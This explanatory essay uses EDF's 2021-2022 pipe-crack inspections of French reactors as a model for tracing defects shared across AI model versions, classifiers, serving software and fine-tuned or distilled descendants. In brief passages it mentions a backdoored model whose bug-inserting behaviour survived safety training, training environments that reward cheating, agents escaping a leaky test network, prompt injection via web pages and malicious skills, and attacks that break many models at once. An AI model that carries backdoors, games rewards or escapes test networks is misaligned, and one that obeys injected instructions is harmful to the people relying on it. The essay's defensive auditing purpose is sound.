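# EDF's 2022 stress-corrosion inspections as a model for auditing AI systems that share a defect

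## What EDF did when the same cracks appeared in several reactors

In the autumn of 2021 Électricité de France (EDF), the utility that runs France's nuclear power stations, found cracks in the emergency cooling pipes of a reactor at Civaux. The reactor next to it had them too. By May 2022 twelve of EDF's 56 reactors were offline while engineers looked for the fault or repaired it, and inspections were still going on in 2026. The cause was stress corrosion cracking, in which mechanical stress and the chemical environment together crack a susceptible metal.

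The case is relevant to AI safety because it involved a shared defect, meaning a fault that is or may be present in many systems because they have something in common. A single AI model can serve millions of people at once, so a fault in it reaches all of them. The twelve reactors that were offline belonged to five series, and half of them were down for planned work anyway, so the common short account that EDF shut down twelve identical reactors is wrong.

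### The reactors and their emergency pipes

France built its reactors in series. ASN, then the national nuclear safety regulator, sorted them by electrical output and design in its annual report on 2022. Of the 32 reactors that produce 900 megawatts (MW) each, the four at Bugey form the CP0 series and the other 28 form the CPY series. Of the 20 that produce 1,300 MW each, eight form the P4 series and twelve form the P'4 series. The four largest, two at Civaux and two at Chooz, produce 1,450 MW each and form the N4 series.

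A fleet is a group of systems in service that share a design or a component. Because its fleet is standardised, EDF can apply what it learns from running one reactor to the others, but a mistake in design, manufacture or maintenance may also be present in all of them. ASNR's *Les centrales nucléaires d’EDF* (2026) opens with this point. (ASNR is the present regulator, formed on 1 January 2025 by the merger of ASN and the technical institute IRSN.) ASNR therefore requires EDF to react quickly when it finds a defect in one plant and to determine rigorously whether the defect is generic.

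All the French reactors heat water in a closed loop, the primary circuit, at a pressure of 155 bar, which stops the water from boiling at about 300 °C. EDF found cracks in two auxiliary systems, first and mainly in the pipes of the safety injection system. If the primary circuit leaks, this system pumps in water to keep the fuel covered and cool, and boron in the water slows the nuclear reaction. The other system, residual heat removal, carries away the heat that the fuel keeps giving off after the reactor is shut down.

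The cracks in the emergency cooling pipes were serious even during normal operation because of their position. IRSN's *Detection of cracks in pipes of the emergency core cooling system* (2021) explains that the damaged elbows sit between the isolation valves and the primary circuit, so no valve can close off a break there. Such a break would itself cause the loss of coolant that the system exists to deal with.

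The reactor could withstand one pipe break because the safety injection system has two independent halves, called trains, and the intact train would keep cooling the core. IRSN worried that several pipes might break at once, in which case cooling might fail. It said an earthquake could cause this by shaking all the pipes together, and so could starting the injection system, which sends cold water into hot pipes.

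Engineers call this a common-mode failure, meaning that several systems fail from a single cause. Suppose each of two trains has a one in a thousand chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. But suppose a tenth of all failures come from a cause that hits both trains together. The chance that both fail is then at least 0.1 × 0.001, or one in ten thousand, which is a hundred times higher. The second train still helps, but much less than its designers counted on.

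### From one reactor to twelve

EDF takes each reactor out of service once every ten years for a long inspection. Civaux 1 began its second ten-yearly outage on 21 August 2021, and technicians used ultrasound to check several welds of the safety injection pipes. ASN's *Stress corrosion phenomenon detected on Civaux 1 and 2* (2022) reports that on 21 October EDF told the regulator it had found "indications" at welds on the pipe elbows. An indication is an echo that may come from a defect or may mean nothing. EDF's information note (2022) reports indications on all four lines of the system. The same check in 2011 had found no defect. EDF cut out the pipe sections and sent them to a laboratory to find out what had caused the echoes.

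EDF checked another reactor before the laboratory results were in. Civaux 2 was the only N4 reactor still due to have this check at its second ten-yearly outage, a few months later. EDF shut it down early, on 20 November according to IRSN, and found similar indications at the same welds.

On 15 December, ASN received the laboratory result, which showed stress corrosion cracking on the inner face of the pipe, close to the weld, where nobody had expected it. The same day, EDF announced in *Reactors of the Civaux and Chooz nuclear power plants* (2021) that it would also stop the two reactors at Chooz, B2 on 16 December and B1 on 18 December. EDF said this was a precaution, since the four reactors use the same technology. ASN gave a more specific reason: earlier ultrasonic checks at both Chooz reactors had also produced indications, which inspectors had classed as spurious. The Civaux result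 cast doubt on that judgement. IRSN approved of the decision because it could not rule out a defect common to the 1,450 MW reactors.

EDF had now halted the whole N4 family, the only family it halted entirely. Halting a system means taking it out of service until someone has checked or repaired it.

After Chooz, the problem appeared in a second reactor design. Penly 1, a P'4 reactor, was in its third ten-yearly outage that winter when a scheduled check found indications on the same pipes. Laboratory analysis in January 2022 confirmed stress corrosion there too, on a smaller scale than at Civaux 1, so EDF could no longer assume that the fault was limited to N4 reactors. On 13 January EDF (2022) extended the outages of all five reactors and said it was drawing up a programme of checks for the entire fleet.

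EDF next reviewed 72 result sheets from the most recent ten-yearly inspections of its 56 reactors, looking for other echoes that inspectors might have dismissed too easily. From these, it identified six reactors to re-inspect soon. Under the February 2022 plan, EDF would check Bugey 3 and Flamanville 1 and 2 during scheduled outages, and would shut down Chinon B3, Cattenom 3 and Bugey 4 specifically for the checks. All six outages were to begin by the end of April, according to ASN's *Stress corrosion phenomenon* (2022). Chronicle.lu's *Cattenom to continue corrosion checks, shutdown periods extended* (2022) reported that Cattenom 3 went offline on 26 March.

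Golfech 1 became the seventh reactor on the list in the same way as Civaux 1 and Penly 1. It was in its third ten-yearly outage when a routine check of the safety injection pipes found indications. In early May Régis Clement, deputy head of nuclear generation at EDF, told investors that the investigation now covered these seven units. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International quoted him as saying that EDF could not yet tell whether the new indications came from stress corrosion, from thermal fatigue (cracking caused by repeated heating and cooling) or from minor flaws in the steel. Several of the twelve reactors were therefore offline because EDF suspected stress corrosion but had not confirmed it.

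EDF took these decisions itself. French law gives the operator prime responsibility for safety, and ASN described the shutdowns as EDF's choice in its editorial on 2022. But when EDF argued early on that the cracks grew slowly and stayed shallow, ASN replied, by 1 March, that EDF still had to show that its studies covered every possible case. By May, EDF had also submitted calculations to show that it could shut a reactor down safely even after losing two of the four injection lines. ASN carried out more than 40 inspections of the problem during 2022.

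### Which twelve reactors

On 17 May 2022, ASN chairman Bernard Doroszczuk told a parliamentary committee that the group consisted of four N4 reactors, five 1,300 MW reactors and three 900 MW reactors. World Nuclear News' *French regulator gives update on corrosion issue* reported the figures, and the committee's record, OPECST's *Présentation du rapport de l’Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN) pour l’année 2021* (2022), gives the date. On 18 May, EDF's *Update nuclear on May 18th 2022* (2022) listed the reactors by name. The table combines EDF's list with ASN's division of the fleet into series.

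| Reactor | Series | Why it was offline | Findings by mid-May 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civaux 1 | N4 (1,450 MW) | Planned ten-yearly outage, then extended | Stress corrosion |
| Civaux 2 | N4 | Early stop, November 2021 | Indications, under investigation |
| Chooz B1 | N4 | Special stop, December 2021 | Stress corrosion |
| Chooz B2 | N4 | Special stop, December 2021 | Indications, under investigation |
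| Penly 1 | P'4 (1,300 MW) | Planned ten-yearly outage, then extended | Stress corrosion |
| Cattenom 3 | P'4 | Special stop, March 2022 | Indications, under investigation |
| Golfech 1 | P'4 | Planned ten-yearly outage | Indications, under investigation |
| Flamanville 1 | P4 (1,300 MW) | Planned outage | Checks under way |
| Flamanville 2 | P4 | Planned outage | Indications, under investigation |
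| Chinon B3 | CPY (900 MW) | Special stop | Stress corrosion at one weld of the residual heat removal system, none in safety injection |
| Bugey 3 | CP0 (900 MW) | Planned outage | Checks under way |
| Bugey 4 | CP0 | Special stop | Checks under way |

The twelve reactors came from all five design series in the fleet. Six would have been producing electricity if EDF had not shut them down early or specially for the checks. The other six were in planned outages, which EDF used for the checks and extended where it found cracks.

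Doroszczuk's twelve reactors were among the 30 offline in France in May 2022, more than half the fleet. The other 18 were down for ordinary maintenance or ten-yearly inspections, not because of corrosion. The division was not exact, since Cattenom 4, which was not one of the twelve, had been in planned maintenance since February and EDF was already planning to examine its pipes during the outage. For 2022 as a whole, ASN said EDF had shut down or kept offline about fifteen reactors because of the cracks.

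The origin of the "twelve identical reactors" is uncertain, but one possible source is the P'4 family, which has twelve members. A short World Nuclear News article described Penly 1 as one of twelve P'4 units and, a paragraph later, reported that twelve reactors were shut down. A hurried reader could easily confuse the two groups. Only three of the twelve reactors shut down, Penly 1, Cattenom 3 and Golfech 1, were P'4 units.

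EDF later concluded that the sixteen reactors in the N4 and P'4 families were at serious risk, and that the remaining 40 were barely vulnerable or not at all. The May list of twelve included seven of those sixteen and five reactors from other families. It left out nine P'4 reactors, including Cattenom 1, which kept running until its planned outage in June. EDF had chosen the twelve from old ultrasound records before it knew what made a pipe prone to cracking, so the omissions were not a blunder, but the list was a rather rough first guess at where the fault lay.

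### Checking the rest of the fleet

In its May statement, EDF said it saw no need to schedule further shutdowns in 2022 and would check the other reactors during their scheduled maintenance. It planned to inspect five 900 MW reactors (Tricastin 3, Gravelines 3, Dampierre 2, Blayais 1 and Saint-Laurent B2) during their ten-yearly outages that year. For 2023, EDF warned the electricity market that some planned outages might last up to 25 weeks, and it provisionally scheduled extra outages at four more reactors.

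EDF had begun a fleet-wide audit, a planned check of every system that may carry a shared defect, whether or not all of them are halted. The audit covered 56 reactors, and EDF halted a minority of them.

By the time ASN accepted the approach on 26 July 2022, laboratories had examined more than 70 welds from eight reactors. The results pointed to the shape of the pipe runs and the stresses in them as the main factors, so EDF could now rank reactors by design instead of by old ultrasonic readings. According to ASN's *Stress corrosion phenomenon affecting nuclear power reactors* (2022), EDF would begin with the most susceptible pipes of the N4 and P'4 reactors and inspect every reactor by 2025. ASN called the strategy appropriate but wanted EDF to inspect Belleville 2, a P'4 reactor, earlier than the planned date of 2024, and expected it to change the programme if new evidence came in.

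In May EDF had told investors that it expected to finish inspecting the fleet by the end of 2023, largely during scheduled outages. The July strategy extended that deadline by two years. EDF also decided to replace the susceptible pipes in the sixteen vulnerable reactors by the end of 2023, whether or not it had found cracks in them. EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2022* records that ten of the sixteen had been treated or were being treated by the time EDF drew up its accounts for the year.

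EDF was still inspecting pipes more than four years after it began with two reactors at one site in late 2021. In May 2026, ASNR reported that the campaign was nearly complete, by which it meant that EDF would have checked about 55% of the potentially affected welds in the two systems by the end of the year. Pipes in other safety systems still had to be examined. Inspectors had by then found more than 80 significant cracks, some deep enough to put the strength of the pipe in doubt, though ASNR judged the situation to be under control. EDF has proposed a long-term monitoring strategy, and ASNR planned to give its position on it in autumn 2026.

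### One AI model, many users

The AI counterpart of a reactor series is a model version. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model's output is useful. The developer then fixes the weights, gives the result a version name and loads copies onto many machines in data centres. Requests from a student in Lyon and a hospital in Osaka to the same model version may go to machines on different continents, but those machines hold identical weights.

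A defect in the weights is therefore in every copy from the day of release, though it may not show in every answer. A model's output is partly random, and many faults appear only with certain kinds of request, so a defect may raise the rate of bad answers without any single user being able to notice.

The deployment does vary between users. A deployment is the model in use in a particular setting, with its own instructions, tools, permissions and safeguards. A shop may use a model to answer questions about opening hours, while a software company may give the same version access to its source code and let it run commands on its servers. A tendency in the weights to follow instructions hidden in a web page could lead to a silly answer at the shop but a break-in at the software company.

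Deployments with different weights can also share a defect if they rely on the same component. For example, a developer may put one safeguard classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, in front of several models. A gap in the classifier then exposes all of them. Penly 1 and Civaux 1 were a roughly similar case, since the reactors had different designs but the same weakness in one set of pipes. An AI fleet is therefore every deployment that runs a given model version or depends on a given component, and a developer may have to redefine the fleet for each new fault.

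Common-mode failure, in which one defect can disable several redundant safety trains at once, is the idea that applies most directly to AI systems. Suppose a company has one copy of a model write software and a second copy check it for security holes. Both copies have the same weights, so if those weights cause the model to miss a certain kind of hole, the second copy will tend to miss what the first one got wrong. The company then has far less protection than two independent checks would give.

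EDF had to examine each N4 reactor for cracks because the reactors shared a design but had different welds and operating histories. Copies of an AI model version have identical weights, so a test that finds a fault in the weights of one copy has found it in all of them. But the copies may be deployed in very different settings, and the developer cannot determine from the test alone where the fault will do harm.

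## Finding out which systems share the fault

EDF had no ready list of pipes that might crack like those at Civaux 1, because nobody had expected stress corrosion there. Flavien Simon, who ran ASN's pressure vessels division, called the discovery accidental in a talk to the American nuclear regulator, *Stress Corrosion Cracking in French Reactors* (2024). EDF had scheduled the cracked weld for inspection because of a different problem, thermal fatigue. Stress corrosion had turned up in French stainless steel pipes before, but only between isolation valves, where the water chemistry can change locally. EDF had to work out why these welds had cracked before it could decide where to look next.

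### Why the pipes cracked

The three ingredients of stress corrosion (stress, material and environment) have to come together in the same place.

Some of the stress dates from construction. A weld shrinks as it cools and pulls on the pipe around it, and part of that pull, called residual stress, stays in the metal permanently. Pressure and temperature add more stress when the reactor runs.

The pipes should have been fairly safe because they are made of low-carbon stainless steel, which resists this kind of cracking better than other grades. But welding also deforms and hardens the metal next to the weld. EDF's laboratory found all the cracks in this hardened metal, according to slides EDF presented in November 2022, published by ANCCLI, the national association of local nuclear information committees.

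Laboratory tests and experience abroad show that heat and dissolved oxygen raise the risk of stress corrosion. EDF found no pollutant in the cracks it analysed, and its data showed little oxygen in the primary water.

The whole fleet has hot primary water and welded stainless steel, so neither could easily explain why only some reactors had cracks. Stress was a more likely explanation, and EDF traced part of it to thermal stratification, in which hot and cold water lie in layers inside a pipe.

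In normal operation, the water in a safety injection pipe hardly moves. But where the pipe joins the primary circuit, the fast flow in the main pipe makes this water swirl and drives hot water into the injection pipe. EDF estimated that the swirl reaches 10 to 20 pipe diameters, or roughly 2.5 to 6 metres in these pipes. If the swirl ends in a horizontal section, hot water lies on top of colder, still water. The top of the pipe then expands more than the bottom, so the pipe tends to bend, which puts stress on the welds.

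This doesn't happen in a short pipe, because it is hot from end to end. In a longer one, the bends and junctions affect how far the swirl reaches and whether layers can form. Two reactors with the same steel and water can therefore put very different loads on their welds.

### Why layout mattered more than age

EDF had to cut out welds to examine them in the laboratory. According to ASN's July 2022 letter accepting EDF's inspection strategy, *Discovery of stress corrosion cracks on several reactors in the NPP fleet*, no other method could yet establish with certainty that a flaw was stress corrosion. EDF also made 84 checks at the plants with a dye that seeps into cracks and makes them visible.

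EDF combined these results with its hypothesis about layout to rank the pipes by susceptibility. The most susceptible were the safety injection pipes on the cold legs of the N4 and P'4 reactors, and the residual heat removal pipes on the hot legs of the N4 reactors. (The hot leg of the primary circuit carries water away from the reactor, and the cold leg brings it back.) EDF rated the pipes of the 900 MW and P4 reactors as only slightly or very slightly susceptible.

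The pattern of cracking was the reverse of what ageing would produce. The N4 reactors had some of the worst cracks, though in 2022 they were the youngest in the fleet and the 900 MW reactors were the oldest. According to EDF, the cracks start early, probably within ten years, and then grow by less than half a millimetre a year. Welding leaves a zone of compressed metal inside the pipe wall, and EDF's simulations showed cracks slowing or stopping when they reached it. If so, for a pipe that had not cracked in its first decade, two more decades would add little risk.

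ASN had doubts about the estimated crack growth rate. The models behind it were extremely sensitive to temperature and stress, and EDF's own analyses suggested that a crack grows in several phases at very different speeds.

The ranking was also based on an uneven sample. EDF's table of laboratory work up to 7 October 2022 lists 116 assessments, and 74 of them concern Civaux 1 and Penly 1, where EDF already knew it had a problem. Only twelve concern 900 MW reactors, which make up more than half the fleet, and two of those came from Fessenheim 2, which EDF had permanently closed in 2020. Twelve welds are too few to rule out the problem in a group of 32 reactors, though they can show that it isn't everywhere.

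Some safety injection pipes in the 28 CPY reactors have a layout similar to that of the N4 pipes that cracked. EDF said that water could not form layers in the CPY pipes. ASN, the regulator, told EDF to demonstrate this or change its inspection plans. It also required checks from January 2023 on pipes that EDF considered less susceptible.

### What the ranking missed

By February 2024 EDF had carried out 972 weld inspections and found 54 cracks more than 2 mm deep. Simon reported that pipes with thermal stratification had the most cracks, as EDF had predicted. But short pipes that were at one temperature throughout also had cracks.

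Most of these cracks were in welds that had been repaired during construction by grinding out a flaw and welding the spot again. Such repairs change the residual stress and can remove the protective compression. All the cracks at least 6 mm deep were in repaired welds, including one found at Penly 1 in early 2023 that went most of the way through the pipe wall.

In 2022, EDF had been reassured about repaired welds because the compressed zone was still present in the one it simulated, and the cracks had stayed shallow in those its laboratory had examined by then. Evidently, neither the simulation nor the sample included the kind of repair that causes deep cracks. In 2024, investigators still did not know exactly which kind that was, since many repaired welds had no cracks. A few cracks were in pipes with neither stratification nor a repair.

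The design family also proved a weaker guide than it had seemed. Temperatures along the pipes were not well known and varied between plants of the same design. EDF said in November 2022 that thermal fatigue and stress corrosion never occurred together in its samples, but in 2023 inspectors found a crack at Chooz B2 caused by both.

EDF's initial ranking was still useful for sending inspectors to the worst pipes first, but it became less useful as a reason not to inspect other pipes. By 2024 EDF was choosing welds to inspect by their repair history as well as the pipe's layout, and ASN required it to sample some pipes outside the high-risk group to test the ranking.

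### Where a shared AI fault can sit

An AI developer that finds a fault also needs to know its cause before it can say which other systems have it. The version name is a starting point, like the reactor series, but versions with different names may share the faulty part. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists the main things AI systems can share, including training data, base weights, the training procedure, and the software and instructions around the model. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds parts of an AI agent's supply chain, such as software packages and prompt templates.

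The table lists five places where a fault can be. A training environment is a simulated task in which a model practises and receives a score. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually for a narrower purpose. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Serving software runs the model on the data centre's machines and passes requests to it.

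| Location of the fault | Systems that share it | Systems that may or may not share it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | All hosted copies of the version, including those resold through cloud platforms; all downloaded copies of an open-weight model | Fine-tuned and distilled models; other versions built from the same weights |
| Training data or training environments | None for certain, since a model may not learn the fault | Every model trained on them, including other companies' models if the material is public |
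| Safeguard classifier | Every deployment behind it, whichever model it uses | Copies resold by a cloud platform, which may use its own safeguards |
| Serving software | Every model that runs on the faulty version, whoever developed it | Models on other software that contains copied code |
| A third party's test setup | Every test result from that setup | Models that the third party passed as safe |

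A fault in the test setup differs from the other shared faults because the models themselves may be fine, so the list to draw up is of the tests that used the setup. If an outside evaluator's scoring program has a bug, the evaluator may have missed dangerous behaviour in every model it tested. If its supposedly closed test network is connected to the internet, every agent it tests there could get out.

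A downloaded copy of an open-weight model has all the faults of the original weights, but it usually runs without the developer's classifier and on serving software the user chooses. The developer may not know who is running it, which makes copies harder to trace than hosted models. When a cloud platform resells access to a model, the developer knows the platform but may not know the final customers.

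Fine-tuned models are the hardest to classify as sharing a fault or not. Ghanem cites an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained a model to insert exploitable bugs under a certain condition and found that later safety training did not remove the behaviour. This suggests that a fault in the weights can survive a good deal of retraining. But in *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) found that systems built on a common base model did not always fail together. They tested the "component-sharing hypothesis", that systems with shared components tend to fail the same people. Shared training data reliably had this effect, but the effect of a shared base model depended on how developers adapted it. Systems failed together more when developers froze the base model and trained only a simple final layer than when they fine-tuned the whole model.

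These models were small by today's standards, but it still seems right that a developer should test every fine-tuned descendant of a defective model, because ancestry alone doesn't show which descendants share the defect.

Distillation, which is widespread, carries faults between models that have no weights in common. For example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. A fault in R1's outputs could therefore reappear in models that most people would attribute to Alibaba or Meta.

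### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

The clearest recent example of a fault spreading across AI products involves the software that serves models and connects them to applications. LiteLLM is an open-source Python package that lets an application send requests to many companies' models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, that contained code for stealing passwords and access keys. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traced the break-in to Trivy, an already compromised security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used in their release process.

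The discovery was as accidental as the one at Civaux. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how Callum McMahon of FutureSearch was trying out a plugin for the coding tool Cursor when his computer ran out of memory. The plugin depended on other software that depended on LiteLLM, so he had installed the package without choosing to. A bug in the malicious code had used up the memory, and without that bug the theft might have gone on for much longer.

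The next task was to find everyone else who had the package. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* found 2,337 packages that listed LiteLLM as a dependency on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public store of Python packages. Of these, 2,054 (88%) would have accepted one of the malicious versions. The other 283 were safe because their developers had pinned LiteLLM to an older version or set an upper limit on the version.

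That search covered only direct dependencies, so it would have missed chains like the one that led to McMahon's computer. It also counted packages that could have pulled in the bad versions, though many probably did not because nobody installed them during the attack.

FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) later gave more than 119,000 over 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figures are more reliable because it runs the store and carried out the quarantine. Neither total shows how many victims there were, since one company's automated systems may download the same package hundreds of times a day.

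Whether a download did harm depended on the version and on how people used it. Version 1.82.8 ran its malicious code as soon as someone installed it. Version 1.82.7 ran it only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy component, so developers who used only other parts of the package were unaffected. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official image were also unaffected, because the image used pinned versions.

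LiteLLM published scripts that searched a company's build logs for the two version numbers, so users could find out which group they were in. It also compared every release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with the original source code and found all of them clean. EDF could never set the limits of its fault so exactly, because welds vary slightly, unlike copies of version 1.82.8, which were all the same file.

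A fault is harder to trace when it spreads to software with a different name. From 2024 onwards, the security company Oligo found the same flaw in several programs for serving AI models. These programs accepted data over the network in a way that could let an attacker run code on the server. Oligo's *ShadowMQ* names software from Meta, NVIDIA, Microsoft and Modular, and the open-source projects vLLM and SGLang.

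The programs shared the flaw because developers had copied code from one project to another, in some cases whole files. The vulnerable file in SGLang opened with a comment saying it was adapted from vLLM. Oligo found the connection by reading the code. A list of installed packages would not have revealed it, since someone running SGLang may not have vLLM installed.

Meta repaired the fault in October 2024, vLLM and NVIDIA in May 2025, and Modular in June 2025. When Oligo published its account, SGLang had only partial fixes, and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research project, had none.

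### How often different models fail together

Software faults of this kind have a definite location. When the fault is in a model's behaviour, there may be no shared file to look for, and a developer may not know whether a rival's model has the same weakness. Several studies have measured how often different models fail in the same way.

Two systems can fail together because they find the same tasks difficult, even if neither copied the other. Suppose an AI builder introduces a flaw in 10% of tasks on average, and an AI checker misses 10% of flaws. If these failures are independent, 1% of tasks end with an undetected flaw. Now suppose half the tasks are easy, with both rates at 1%, and half are hard, with both at 19%. The averages are still 10%, but the share of tasks with an undetected flaw rises to 1.81%, because the checker misses more flaws on the tasks where the builder introduces more.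 The extra 0.81 percentage points are the covariance of the two rates, a measure of how much they rise and fall together.

To measure this in practice, Ghanem proposes dividing the share of the builder's own flaws that the checker misses by the share it misses among flaws from another source. A result of 1 means independence. In the example, the checker misses 18.1% of the builder's flaws and 10% of the others, which gives 1.81. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody had yet measured this across building, defending and attacking software together. There is evidence, however, for pairs of models and for programs that models have written.

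*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. For 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, the average across pairs was 42%, against about 13% for random guessing. For 71 models answering 14,042 questions on another, it was 60%. Each of those questions had three wrong answers, so guessing would produce a match one time in three.

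Two models' wrong answers matched more often if the models came from the same company or had the same base architecture. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them. A match that close suggests a common origin, so error patterns may reveal relationships that companies have not disclosed.

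The comparison with random guessing probably overstates how much the models have in common. Both people and models are more likely to choose some wrong answers than others. If the official answer is wrong, all the good models will appear to make the same error.

Ali (2026) gives another reason for care in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*. Ali looked for groups of questions that models tended to get right or wrong together, which would suggest that the questions required the same knowledge. Across 24 models, the largest pattern after accounting for overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, which came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Without that model, only a small excess remained.

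The results for forecasting look more dramatic, but they reflect bad luck as well as shared faults. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were known by then, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. If an unlikely event happens, even excellent forecasters who worked separately will all be wrong in the same direction.

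Programming gives a cleaner test because a program's output is either right or wrong. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers work separately on the same program, which made a simplified decision about whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with coding agents, AI systems that write and test software on their own.

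Ron and colleagues gave the original specification to 23 models in five agent systems and asked each for a version in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed an entry test of 200 cases. The researchers ran these 48 programs on a million random inputs. From each program's own failure rate, they calculated that 115 inputs should make two or more programs fail if failures were independent. The actual number was 429.

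Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. The other 21 form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Pairs from the same agent system matched exactly only modestly more often (34 of 52, or 65%) than pairs from different systems (87 of 158, or 55%).

The main cause was a mistake in geometry. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the agents' programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Each of the three programming languages had 419 shared failures when counted separately, so this mistake may account for nearly all of the 429. The study found a single widespread fault in one small program, which provides little evidence of how many such faults there are elsewhere. It does show that using a different company,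 model and programming language may not be enough to avoid a shared fault.

Campos (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar result in a broader study of code, using 224 problems, twelve models and five programming languages. Campos combined programs by majority vote and measured how much more reliable the group was than a single program. Groups of three achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and groups of five 44%. When all the programs came from one model, the figure fell below 30%. Different models therefore share some of their faults but not all, and copies of the same model share more.

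*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, October 2026) measures something closer to a security fault. It counts how many different attacks it takes to break a given share of a group of models, then divides by the size of the group. The score is 0.1 if one attack breaks all of ten models, and 1 if every model needs its own attack. A low score means that the models share weaknesses, even if each of them is fairly hard to break.

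The researchers took groups of language models and fine-tuned every model in a group on outputs from the same teacher. For a group of eight models from five developers, breaking them all took an average of 5.4 attacks before this training, 4.1 after training on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and 3.8 after further training on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. For a group of five Qwen models and one Llama model, the average fell from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7.

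These numbers are estimates, because the search for attacks may miss a more efficient set. Some of the drop may come from fine-tuning itself, which can weaken a model's safeguards regardless of which model is the teacher. But in a third group, of ten small models, the score for breaking 85% of them fell by 15%, while the average robustness of the individual models fell by about 5%, so testing each model separately would have missed most of the change.

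These results suggest that a developer that has just found a fault should first check models that share weights or a teacher with the faulty one, then capable models from other companies, which can have the same fault without any known connection. Like EDF's ranking, this one reflects how likely each model is to be affected, and a low-ranked model may still have the fault.

### The records that make tracing possible

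EDF's plan to inspect every repaired weld depended on construction files, some of them decades old, that showed where the repairs were. But EDF could not determine from its records how many passes (runs of molten metal along the joint) each weld had taken. More passes mean more deformation at the root of the weld, so this number should help to predict which welds will crack. EDF had to estimate it from the welding method, since some methods lay down more metal at a time than others.

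A working group of Western European regulators, which ASN chaired, recommended that for new reactors, manufacturers record all welding parameters, including repairs, and that the operator keep the records for as long as the plant runs. The group also called it good practice to measure some welds before a plant starts up, so that later inspectors have a baseline.

For an AI model, the equivalent of the weld file is a record of the weights it started from, the datasets and training environments the developer used, and the other models whose outputs it was trained on. A developer that does not keep this record may be unable to reconstruct it later, because the finished weights contain no readable list of what went into them. If the developer then discovers that one training environment rewarded cheating, it will not know which versions of its models were trained in that environment.

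No developer can keep a complete record of its model's descendants, since outsiders can distill a hosted model or fine-tune an open one without reporting it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues mention versions of five developers' open models that had been further trained on outputs "attributed to" Claude Opus 4.5. The wording is cautious because the origin of such data is often known only from what someone wrote on a download page.

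The other record is a component list, which gives the exact version of every package, classifier and piece of serving software in a deployment. For Python software, PyPI recommends a lock file, which includes a checksum for each package. A checksum is a short code calculated from the package's contents. If anyone alters the package, the checksum no longer matches, whereas a plain list of names and version numbers can't be used to detect the change.

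Component lists can also miss shared faults. They would not have shown the code that SGLang copied from vLLM unless someone had also recorded where the code came from. A checksum also can't show what a component will do. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* describes registries of skills for AI agents, where one malicious entry can reach every agent that installs skills automatically. That entry's checksum may be correct, because the danger is in what the skill leads the agent to do.

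Neither record covers the tools and permissions of each deployment, and much of that information is in the hands of the developer's customers.

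## Choosing what to stop and what to keep running

EDF could immediately halt a reactor that might have cracked pipes or keep it running until its next planned outage. From April 2022, every reactor still in operation ran with extra monitoring and gentler handling until inspectors reached it.

French reactors stop every 12 to 18 months to reload fuel, according to *Bilan électrique 2022* (2023), the annual review by RTE, the French transmission grid operator. Waiting until one of these stops to inspect a reactor was attractive because little extra electricity generation would be lost. But EDF had to show that a cracked pipe would hold until then, and that the reactor would remain safe if it did not.

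### How deep a crack can be

IRSN's *Corrosion sous contrainte affectant les réacteurs EDF* (2022) explains how engineers decide whether a cracked pipe can stay in service. They add 1 mm to the measured depth of the crack to allow for measurement error, then add the growth they expect during the coming period of operation. The total has to stay below the critical depth.

The critical depth is the deepest a crack can be while a calculation still shows that the metal will not start to tear. The calculation assumes the worst combination of loads and applies a safety factor to them. A deeper crack might not break the pipe, but EDF could no longer guarantee that the pipe would hold. Simon put the critical depth at about 5 to 7 mm, in pipe walls 20 to 25 mm thick. Most of the cracks EDF had found by early 2024 were less than 6 mm deep.

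Suppose the critical depth is 6 mm and inspectors measure a 4 mm crack. Allowing 1 mm for measurement error leaves 1 mm for growth. At 0.5 mm a year, which EDF gave as the worst case, the pipe can stay in service for two years, longer than the time between fuel reloads. At 1 mm a year, it can stay in service for only one year, and the next planned outage may come too late.

ASN's doubts about the 0.5 mm figure were therefore directly relevant to how long a reactor could wait, though ASN proposed no replacement figure. The Cour des comptes' *La maintenance du parc électronucléaire d'EDF en France* (2025), a report by the national audit court, notes that stress corrosion cracks can grow by up to 1 mm a year.

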